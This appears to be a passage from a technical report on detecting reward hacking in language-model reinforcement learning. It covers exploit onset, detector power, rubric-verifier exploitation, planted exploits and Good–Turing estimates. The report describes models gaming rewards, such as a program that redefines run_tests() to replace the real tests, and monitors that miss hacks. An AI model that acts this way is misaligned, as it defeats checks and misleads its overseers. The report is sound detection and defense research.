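Selecting among recipes invalidates the bound. Suppose a team tries ten recipes with ten seeds each, and every recipe has a true hacking probability of 26%. Each recipe has a 5% chance of ten clean seeds, so there is a 40% chance that at least one looks clean. If the team reports only that recipe, the actual confidence level of its 95% bound is much lower than 95%. Running ten new seeds of the chosen recipe would restore the guarantee.

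### Deciding how many seeds to run

A team that wants to show a hacking probability below 10% could plan for 29 clean seeds. Whether this is a sensible plan depends on how likely the recipe is to pass. One could calculate that chance for a single assumed hacking probability, but the team doesn't know the true one. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, instead average the chance of passing over a range of plausible values, weighted by how likely the planners think each one is. They call the result assurance:

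assurance = ∫ P(pass | p) f(p) dp

Here f is the design prior, the planners' beliefs about p before the test. It affects only the choice of plan. Whoever judges the results can use the ordinary zero-failure bound or a more sceptical prior, so the planners' optimism doesn't make the test easier to pass. (The word has another meaning in Joshi (2023), *Computation of reliability statistics for finite samples of success-failure experiments*, where assurance is the level at which reliability and confidence are equal. Ten clean trials have an assurance of 83.5% in that sense, whatever anyone believed beforehand.)

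Suppose the developers' design prior is f(p) = 19(1 − p)^18, which has a mean of 5%. The chance of passing the 29-seed test is (1 − p)^29, which averages 19/48, or 40%, over the prior. So the developers should expect to do up to 29 runs and, more likely than not, see at least one fail. Using 46 seeds and allowing one failure raises the average chance of passing to 50%, and using 75 seeds and allowing three failures raises it to 60%.

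More seeds can't raise the assurance indefinitely. Wilson and Farrow give the example of an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant, which has to start on at least 96% of demands. Under their original design prior, a standard binomial test needed 227 trials for an assurance of 50%, and even 100,000 trials raised it only to 79.4%. The limit was 80%, because the prior gave the generator only an 80% chance of meeting the target. After they updated the prior with records from 63 similar generators, most of which had failed on fewer than 3% of demands, 74 trials were enough for an assurance of 50%.

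In the hacking example, the developers' prior gives the recipe an 86% chance of meeting the 10% target, so no number of seeds can raise the assurance above 86%. If that is too low, they have to change the recipe or the proxy, or accept a weaker target.

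## How a rare exploit is found and reinforced

Each time an exploit earns reward in training, it becomes more likely to occur again, so an exploit that starts out very rare can end up in most rollouts. Heart valve testing is different because engineers can assume that a fracture in one valve leaves the others unchanged.

The time to onset is the wait until the policy first samples the exploit, plus the time the exploit then takes to go from rare to common. The wait depends on how rare the exploit is and how many rollouts each step produces. The growth time also depends on the learning rate and on what other behaviors the reward reinforces.

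### Waiting for the first success

Suppose the policy exploits the tests in 1 rollout out of 100,000, and nothing changes that rate. The chance that the invented run of 102,400 rollouts never contains the exploit is

(1 − 0.00001)^102,400 ≈ e^−1.024 ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such runs would never sample the exploit, so even a perfect detector would find nothing in them. The average wait for the exploit is 100,000 rollouts, or about 390 of the run's 400 steps, so many of the other runs would sample it too late for it to spread. If the exploit were ten times as common, the average wait would be 39 steps, and almost every run would sample it.

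The first success produces an update that strongly favours the exploit. If that success is the only passing rollout in a group of 16, its advantage is about +3.9 when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation and +0.94 when it doesn't. But one update changes the policy only slightly, and the exploit may not appear again for many steps.

### Growth with a single parameter

A toy model made for this report shows how an exploit's growth depends on its starting rate. The model leaves out almost everything except reinforcement. The policy has one parameter θ, and it exploits the tests with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). An exploit earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the policy can earn reward only by exploiting the tests.

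The average reward is then p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent with learning rate η moves the parameter at the rate

dθ/dt = η p(1 − p)

Each unit of change in θ changes p by p(1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)²

A rare exploit therefore grows slowly for two reasons. The policy seldom samples it, and a given push on θ barely moves a probability that is close to zero. Integrating from the starting rate p₀ to one half gives the time to 50%:

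T = (1/η) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] ≈ 1/(η p₀)

Now divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)). This strengthens the push when the exploit is rare, and the equations become

dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

T = (2/η) × (1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) ≈ 2/(η√p₀)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for GRPO with a perfect checker, where it describes how correct answers displace wrong ones. An exploit that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to reach 50% probability under the plain gradient, but only about 10 times as long with the division. Much of that time passes while the exploit is still rare. Under the plain gradient, the first doubling of its probability takes about half the total time.

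The square-root law assumes very large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the expected update for groups of any size G. A group provides no signal if every rollout in it scores the same, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16 and an exploit rate of 0.1%, that is 98.4% of groups. When p is far below 1/G, the expected update is about p√(G − 1), which is proportional to p again. With groups of 16, dividing by the standard deviation then makes a rare exploit grow about four times as fast, but the time it takes to reach a few per cent of rollouts still scales as 1/p₀.

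### Planted words

Prime Intellect secretly rewarded particular words and measured how much their use grew from different starting rates. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The table compares the results with those of each version of the toy model, with η chosen to match the result for "midnight".

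| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% | Toy model, divided advantages | Toy model, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | > 100 | 58 | 165 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 | 83 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 | 56 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Tuesday" was ten times rarer than "midnight" and would have taken between five and six times as long to reach 50%, but its run stopped just short of that level. The toy model predicts about three times as long with divided advantages and nine times with the plain gradient. It has only one parameter, but it ranks the words correctly and gets the times roughly right.

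It predicts the times inaccurately at both ends. "Forgotten" took longer than either version predicts. "Copper" and "ocean" took almost the same time, although "ocean" was 50% more common, while "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper". The times don't show the relationship flattening below 1%, although Prime Intellect describes it that way. Each doubling of the starting rate saved about three steps above 1%, compared with more than 55 for one doubling between "Tuesday" and "copper".

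The words also differ in ways that the starting rate doesn't capture. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it hardly changed the other tracked words. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the share of stories containing each of nine other words by more than five percentage points, including a rise of 20 points for "iron". The model had shifted towards a different kind of story in which a weekday made sense. A one-parameter policy can't shift in this way because it has no other behaviour to change.

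The starting rates are uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, so the researchers probably counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. In that case, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of "Tuesday" runs from about 0.004% to 0.87%, and the order of the three rarest words could easily be wrong. Prime Intellect also reports one time per word, with no spread across seeds.

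### Competition from the intended task

In other runs, the model also had to meet visible requirements, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The training reward was a weighted average of the visible score and a hidden reward for the word "silver". The researchers varied how they scored the visible task:

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
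|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The "silver" hack spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its visible score, either because it almost never scored or because it already had the maximum. It took longer to spread when the model had something legitimate to learn. A rule against the letter "v" encouraged the hack, even though "silver" contains that letter, because the rule also capped the visible score.

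Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that a hack takes off only if the hidden reward varies between rollouts in a batch, the starting policy sometimes produces the hack, and the gradient from the visible task doesn't dominate. The toy model has no visible task, so it always meets the last condition. The need for all three conditions is one reason a starting rate is a poor forecast by itself. Deng and colleagues also found that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine onset.

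"Silver" earned a bonus on top of the visible score, but a coding exploit, such as a program that overwrites its tests, usually earns the same reward as an honest solution. Its advantage is therefore largest on hard tasks, where few others in the group pass. In a group of 16 where advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lone exploit gets about +3.9 if nobody solves the task, +0.9 if eight others solve it honestly, and zero if all the others do.

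*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding environment of this kind. The prompt states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the model's program. If the program defines its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real tests. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten seeds. Each run had 400 steps of 256 rollouts, the same size as the invented run. They counted a run as hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct solutions.

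The starting model solved 20% of a hard set of problems, and all ten runs on that set hacked. It solved 49% of an easier set, on which six of ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This need not conflict with the result for "silver", which spread quickly when the visible task was too easy. A model that solves half of its problems still has plenty to learn, so the easier set is closer to Prime Intellect's middle settings than to the ones where the visible score was already 1.0.

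Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for when hacks gain ground on correct answers. Let q be the share of hacks among the answers that the checker accepts. In a continuous version of training without sampling noise, q grows at a given moment if and only if

L + qD > 0

D, which is never negative, measures how much the parameter changes that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct answers. L measures a side effect of learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones. It is positive if that learning favours hacks over correct answers and negative if it does the opposite.

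When hacks are very rare, qD is almost zero, so the sign of L determines whether hacking becomes more or less common. For example, with L = −0.05 and D = 1, hacking becomes less common while hacks make up less than 5% of accepted answers, and more common above that. Below that threshold, every hack still earns full reward, but learning from honest answers moves the policy away from hacking faster than the few rewarded hacks can move it back. The threshold shifts as L and D change during training, and Moya and colleagues stress that growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

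### Whether an exploit can be too rare

Prime Intellect concludes that hacks have "no rarity floor" and that rare ones just take longer. The lowest rate it tried was 0.16%, at which the word appears about once every five steps with a batch size of 128. An exploit with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 780 steps to appear at that batch size, and 88% of 100-step runs would never sample it. The experiments therefore tested how an exploit grows from a low rate, but not how long a rarer one takes to appear.

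Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested much lower frequencies. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest but is sometimes permanently broken, so after two failures it is better to switch to another tool. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed that switch, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. Switching is a legitimate move, not a hack, but reinforcement works the same way for any behaviour that earns reward.

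They then ran reinforcement learning for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts in total, as in the invented run. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. When the games had shown the switch in at most 1 of every 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as many attempts.

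This supports the view that rare behaviours can emerge, but slowly. For a switch ten times rarer than 1 in 232, the researchers estimate that half of the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original training budget.

The best predictor of whether a run would take off was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, calculated from the starting model. The chance of taking off was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. Counting attempts worked less well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

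In the invented run, an exploit with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear in about one group. If the threshold of 35 groups also applied there, a 50% chance of take-off would require about 3.5 million rollouts, or nearly 14,000 steps. That threshold probably doesn't carry over, since the puzzle models needed two to three times as many groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer. The gap between first appearance and take-off matters more than the exact threshold, because a detector that checks every rollout could flag isolated hacks long before they spread, while someone watching only the average hacking rate would miss them.

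In other experiments too, reinforcement learning failed to amplify behaviours that were not especially rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a 40-step plateau. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, although Prime Intellect's model had learned to use "copper" from a lower starting rate. Khalifa and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even after the fine-tuning that led most of their other models to hack.

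Rad and colleagues point out that an algorithm cannot reinforce behavior the policy never produces. Language models give almost any text some probability, but many training systems sample only from the more likely next words, which can give an unusual exploit zero probability at first.

Partial credit can let a model learn exploits that start below that floor. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behaviours with a negligible starting probability if the reward also gave credit for near misses. By the same reasoning, a proxy that rewards each passed test could teach a model to hard-code one expected answer, then two, and eventually all of them, even if the starting model would never hard-code them all at once. The starting rate of the complete exploit would then be a poor predictor of how long it takes to emerge.

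### Whether the hazard falls over a run

Until a run samples its first exploit, its hazard (the chance that the next step produces one) depends only on the current policy's exploit rate. With 256 rollouts per step and an exploit rate of p_t at step t, the hazard is about 256 × p_t. No exploit has been rewarded yet, so p_t changes only as a side effect of other learning. The Weibull shape b is above 1 if that learning raises p_t and below 1 if it lowers p_t.

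Some of the evidence suggests that the probability of a rare action can fall during training. In the puzzle runs that never learned to switch, training cut the starting model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The usual tool still worked most of the time, so training kept reinforcing it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how standard policy-gradient training can get stuck near an inferior policy for an exponentially long time, and can at first make the best action less likely. The toy model cannot show such a fall because it has only two actions.

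But the puzzle experiments suggest that the hazard of take-off rises during a run. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a fixed budget among several restarts from the starting model and counted the seeds in which at least one restart took off. A single uninterrupted run took off in 9 of 10 seeds, but when the budget was split into eight short runs per seed, only 3 of 10 seeds had a take-off. If the hazard were constant, dividing the budget would make no difference. The long runs most likely built on early successes that each restart threw away. When the researchers continued 30 failed runs, 21 took off.

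Wong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on coding. They extended all ten runs on the easier problems, each with a different seed, from 400 to 800 steps to check whether hacking had only been delayed. For every seed, the hacking rate on test problems was nearly the same at 800 steps as at 400, so the four runs that had not started hacking by step 400 still had not by step 800.

A constant hazard fits these results poorly. If six in ten runs start hacking within 400 steps, a run that hasn't started would have a 40% chance of going another 400 steps without hacking, and the chance that all four do is about 2.6%. But the estimate of six in ten is rough because it comes from only ten seeds. The four clean extensions alone put an upper bound of 53% on the chance that a run with no hacking in its first half starts in its second.

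The learning rate could also explain the result. The 400-step runs used a cosine schedule, so if the extension kept their final, near-zero rate, the policies could barely change. The seeds may also have differed from the start, because each one shuffled the order of the problems. If some orders lead to hacking and others almost never do, the vulnerable runs hack early and the remaining runs look increasingly safe, even though the hazard within each run hasn't fallen.

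The exploit in the extension was also easy to find, since the prompt named the function to overwrite, and all ten runs on the hard problems ended up hacking. The extension therefore tested whether a readily available exploit takes over late in training, not whether a longer run finds one that the policy has never sampled. If an exploit keeps a steady rate of 1 in 100,000, extending the invented run from 400 to 800 steps lowers the chance of never sampling it from 36% to 13%.

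## Whether the run could have shown an exploit

A run's power is the probability that it would have shown hacking if an exploit of a stated kind existed. For example, an exploit that occurs in 1 in 100,000 rollouts has a 64% chance of appearing in the hypothetical run of 102,400 rollouts, and the detector then has to catch it. When power is low, a run will probably look clean whether or not the exploit exists.

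### Detector sensitivity

Let p be the share of rollouts that contain the exploit, and let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of those rollouts that it flags. A rollout then contains a flagged exploit with probability sp, and the chance of at least one flag in n independent rollouts is

power = 1 − (1 − sp)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−spn)

With s = 0.5, p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 102,400, spn is 0.512 and the power is 40%. The run would show no exploit 60% of the time even though one existed.

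Nobody knows p in advance, so developers can instead report the smallest exploit rate that the run had a good chance of revealing. Solving for p gives

p = −ln(1 − power) / (sn)

which is 1.61/(sn) for 80% power and 3.00/(sn) for 95%. For the invented run, the rates per 100,000 rollouts are:

| Detector sensitivity | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
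| 1% | 157 | 293 |

The last column is the rule-of-three bound divided by the sensitivity, s, which has to cover every stage between the rollout and the report. If a detector flags half of all exploits and reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of those, s is 0.4.

The formula treats p as constant, but an exploit becomes much easier to detect once training reinforces it. When half of the 256 rollouts in a step are hacks, a detector with 5% sensitivity still flags about six of them. An exploit can become common in a run without being noticed only if the detector's sensitivity to it is close to zero.

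A detector's average sensitivity can hide the fact that it misses some types of exploit entirely. A detector with a sensitivity of 50% might flag half the instances of every type, or it might flag every instance of half the types and none of the others. For an exploit that occurs in 1 out of 10,000 rollouts, the first detector gives the invented run a power of 99.4%. With the second, the power is nearly 100% for half the types and stays at zero for the rest, even with more rollouts. Sensitivity should therefore be reported separately for each type. Penalizing flagged behaviour during training can also lower sensitivity, because the policy may keep the forms of a hack that the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses toy environments designed to have this property.

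### Known exploits and independent checks

A detector for known exploit types, such as one that searches for edits to test files, can reveal an exploit from a single rollout, but it may miss nearly all exploits of types that nobody has listed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run whose developers audited the training environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Some of the problems were broken tasks, and others were leaks. One coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left reference solutions on a branch of the project's history.

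Developers can also compare the proxy with an independent, stronger check, such as a larger hidden test suite or expert graders. They don't have to anticipate the exploit, because anything that raises the proxy score without solving the task widens the gap between the two scores. But honest mistakes also create a gap, since every test suite passes some wrong programs. To identify an exploit, developers therefore have to show that the gap has grown or that the real pass rate has fallen.

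This can take a large sample. Suppose the stronger check passes 50% of rollouts from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the developers want to be able to detect a fall to 48%. With n rollouts from each of two checkpoints, the difference between the observed pass rates has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/n). A standard 5% significance test requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To reach that 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting 2.80 standard errors equal to 0.02 gives

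n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

rollouts per checkpoint, or about 16,200 for 95% power. Detecting a five-point drop takes only about 1,570, because the sample size depends on the square of the difference. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the rollouts should cover many tasks.

Running both checks on the same rollouts is more efficient, because the developers can count the rollouts that pass the proxy and fail the stronger check. With about 1,500 rollouts per checkpoint, they have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 3% to 5%. That two-point rise is 2,000 times larger than an exploit rate of 1 in 100,000, so such comparisons are poor at revealing rare exploits, though they are good at revealing unfamiliar ones that have already spread.

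### Measuring the gap with rubrics

Many open-ended tasks have no test suite, so developers reward the model for meeting a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model, the verifier, checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

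The paper computes its "exploitation rate" every 25 steps, using only the criteria that the verifier credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
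| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate for the weak medical verifier starts at 39%, although only 10.3% of its judgements before training were false credits. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because a criterion whose verdict has just flipped is more likely to be one that the verifier judges unreliably. The rise in the rate during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than its level.

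HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed the drop in quality. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that needs no second judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, the correlation between this measure and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. They trained only one seed per setting, so these figures don't show how much repeat runs would differ.

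*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses CHERRL, an environment built with a known exploit, to define the onset of reward hacking. A judge scores each answer normally, and the training reward adds 0.5 to that score if the answer has an arbitrary feature, such as praising itself. The reward gap is the average bonus at each step.

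Onset is the first step at which the gap reaches one threshold and the feature's share of top-scoring answers reaches another, after smoothing over five steps. The researchers combined gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and reported the full range:

| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 definitions |
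|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing phrases | Medical | 68 | 68–79 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 116 | 115–161 |
| Three-part format | Instruction following | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 478 | 478–492 |
| Friendly closing phrases | Instruction following | none | none |
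| Three-part format | Medical | none | none |

The choice of thresholds has little effect on the onset when a hack spreads suddenly. But the three-part format spread gradually on the instruction-following task, and there the choice moves the onset by up to 142 steps.

### When the stronger check is wrong

Random mistakes in the stronger check reduce power. If it wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, a true difference of two points appears as 1.6 points, and the sample needed for 80% power grows from 9,800 to about 15,300 per checkpoint. A larger sample can make up for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that the stronger check shares with the proxy, because an exploit that both wrongly pass creates no gap between their scores.

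Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agrees with human graders about as well as those graders agree with one another, so it makes many mistakes. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit also makes the exploitation rate an underestimate. If each judge independently caught 80% of false credits, all three would catch a given one only 51% of the time.

The rubric was a larger shared weakness. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the verifier and the panel agreed closely throughout training, which made the run look fairly healthy. The panel's three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight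 rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A better verifier would not have fixed this imbalance, because it would have applied the same incomplete rubric.

Optimization can also produce answers that the gold judge overrates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes experiments in which researchers trained policies against judges that reason before scoring. The separate gold judge also overrated the resulting policy's answers, and the policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Proxy and gold scores can then rise together, so the run looks successful and shows no sign of an exploit. A second judge is therefore most useful if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. People grading a sample by hand or a program that checks facts might meet that condition more reliably than another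 language model.

### Planted exploits as positive controls

Laboratories test their methods with positive controls, which are samples known to contain the target substance. If a test misses it in those samples, its other negative results mean little. Developers can likewise plant exploits of graded difficulty, run the same recipe, and count how many training finds and how many the detector flags. This measures discovery, reinforcement and detection together, so developers don't have to guess p and s separately.

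CHERRL amounts to eight such controls. In two of the eight runs, the model never adopted the planted feature, so those runs showed no exploit even though the reward had a known flaw. If all eight runs had stopped at step 400, as the invented run did, only four would have had an onset, and self-praise would have appeared safe on both tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared the odds of seeing each planted feature in successful and unsuccessful answers from the first 60 steps. Particular words were slightly more common in successful answers to instruction-following tasks (an odds ratio of 1.09), while self-praise was much less common (0.53). On both tasks, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. This fits the effect that Moya and colleagues describe, in which learning from honest answers can help or hinder a rare hack. A set of planted exploits should therefore include some that conflict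 with good work.

Two simple monitors and an AI agent were also tested on the six hacked runs. The monitors read three rollouts at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. Each monitor missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving one of them the proxy score as well didn't help. The agent compared early rollouts with late ones and flagged all six runs. A friendly closing phrase looks normal in a single answer, so the hack is visible only as an increase in how often such phrases appear. With only six runs, the 95% lower bound on the agent's sensitivity to hacks of this kind is 61%. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure false alarms.

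*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows how to grade difficulty more finely. It hides a file containing the solution to a word puzzle at six levels of difficulty, from plainly accessible to encrypted and buried in a maze of folders. Five models each made 30 attempts per level, and the hack rate fell as the difficulty rose. Two models cheated on every attempt at the easiest level and never at any other. However, zero hacks in 30 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%, and these tests used finished models. Reinforcement learning could amplify an exploit far rarer than that, so developers would still need to train on the harder levels.

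For the invented run, useful controls might include five exploits at each of three starting rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. EleutherAI's library of 26 exploit types could supply some of them. If training found all five at the highest rate, two at the middle rate and none at the lowest, the developers could claim reasonable power only at the highest rate. Even there, finding five out of five would give a 95% lower bound of only 55% on the detection rate. The controls should go into separate runs, because a planted exploit that takes over a run also changes what else the policy learns.

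### Estimating what nobody has found

Software testers have long planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. As Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, explains, Harlan Mills proposed planting S faults and counting how many planted faults (F) and real faults (R) the testers find. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the program started with about

S × R / F

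real faults. In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers plant 100 faults, then find 73 of them and 219 real ones. The estimate is 100 × 219/73 = 300 real faults, of which 81 remain.

If the testers find no real fault, this estimate is zero, however few of the planted faults they found. Mills's method then gives a confidence level of S/(S + 1), provided that they keep testing until they have found all S planted faults. Ten planted faults give 10/11, or 91%, and reaching 98% takes 49. This confidence level is a power, the probability of finding a real fault if there is one, although Pfleeger interprets it as the probability that the software has no faults. Suppose there is one real fault, as hard to find as each of the ten planted ones. Each of the 11 is then equally likely to be found last, and the testers miss the real fault only if it comes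 last, which happens 1 time in 11. Converting this power into a probability that no fault exists requires a prior belief and a Bayes factor.

Planted faults are often too easy to find. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that people tend to plant faults that are simple to define. In practice, planting faults, or seeding, has given good estimates of how many easy faults remain but poor estimates for hard ones. Harder faults can be planted. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 408 programs, each containing one planted error. Some planted errors were very hard to find, as were some real ones. But errors of the same type varied widely in how hard they were to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one.

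The Good–Turing estimator doesn't require planting anything. It estimates the probability that the next sample will belong to a type not yet seen:

number of types seen exactly once / number of samples

If many types have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, which tests a program on automatically generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, an image-processing library had not crashed, and 447 paths through its code had each occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447/63.6 million, or 7 in a million. A first crash would count as a new path, so its probability could be no higher than that.

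If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much smaller upper bound on the crash rate, about 5 in 100 million. Good–Turing is more useful when people can't reliably recognize failures but can sort samples into types. Developers could group rollouts by the files they edit and the commands they run, then read one example from each group. If 205 of the groups from 102,400 rollouts contained only one rollout each, Good–Turing would estimate that about 0.2% of further rollouts would use an unfamiliar strategy. If none of the examples was a hack and each group contained only one strategy, hacks could make up at most about 0.2% of further rollouts.

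The 0.2% is an estimate and could be too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) calls the Good–Turing estimate a conservative upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. But in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time. The estimate can also be far too high if one sample reveals many types at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a single execution opens a new region of a program and the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to an impossible 10.21. Counting the executions that contain a type seen only once, rather than the types themselves, gives 0.03.

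Training also complicates the estimate, because the estimator describes the sampler that produced the data, and training keeps changing that sampler. *NOVA* (2026) applies the estimator only to the current version of a generator, but the rollouts in the invented run came from 400 successive versions. A closer parallel to training is *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), which studied fuzzers that adapt their search as they go. Standard estimators substantially understated the risk, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search adapts, so an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

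Both error seeding and Good–Turing fail if the unknown exploits are harder to find than the known ones. That is likely after an audit, because faults that survive testing tend to be harder to find, as lecture slides from Colorado State University point out. If training finds nine of ten planted exploits but has only a 10% chance of finding the real one, the estimated power is 90% but the true power is 10%. Even if Good–Turing correctly estimates that unseen strategies are very rare, a longer run could still find and reinforce one. An exploit that resembles an ordinary solution wouldn't count as unseen, because it would fall into an existing group.

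An exploit that is hard for people to think of may still be easy for a policy to find. The auditors missed the leaks in *Avalon-M1* before launch, but the leaks came to light during training. For exploits like these, the planted examples may give a fair idea of how readily training finds them but overstate how reliably the detector recognizes them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing risk to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. By the same reasoning, an estimate from the invented run covers only optimizers no stronger than the one that produced its rollouts.

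## How a clean run should change an estimate

A clean run is evidence that a proxy isn't exploitable, and the strength of that evidence depends on the run's power, meaning its chance of revealing an exploit if one exists. The evidence is strong if the run would almost certainly have revealed an exploit, but a clean result should barely change the estimate if the run would probably have looked clean either way.

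### The Bayes factor

Suppose the proxy either is or isn't exploitable at this budget. Assume that an unexploitable proxy always gives a clean run. An exploitable one gives a clean run with probability 1 − power. The ratio of these two probabilities is the Bayes factor in favour of "not exploitable at this budget":

Bayes factor = 1 / (1 − power)

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. A prior probability of 30% that the proxy is not exploitable means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At 20% power the factor is 1.25, which raises the odds to 0.54 and the probability to 35%. At 95% power the factor is 20, and the probability rises to 90%.

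| Prior probability that the proxy is unexploitable | 20% power | 50% power | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 35% | 46% | 68% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 88% | 97% |

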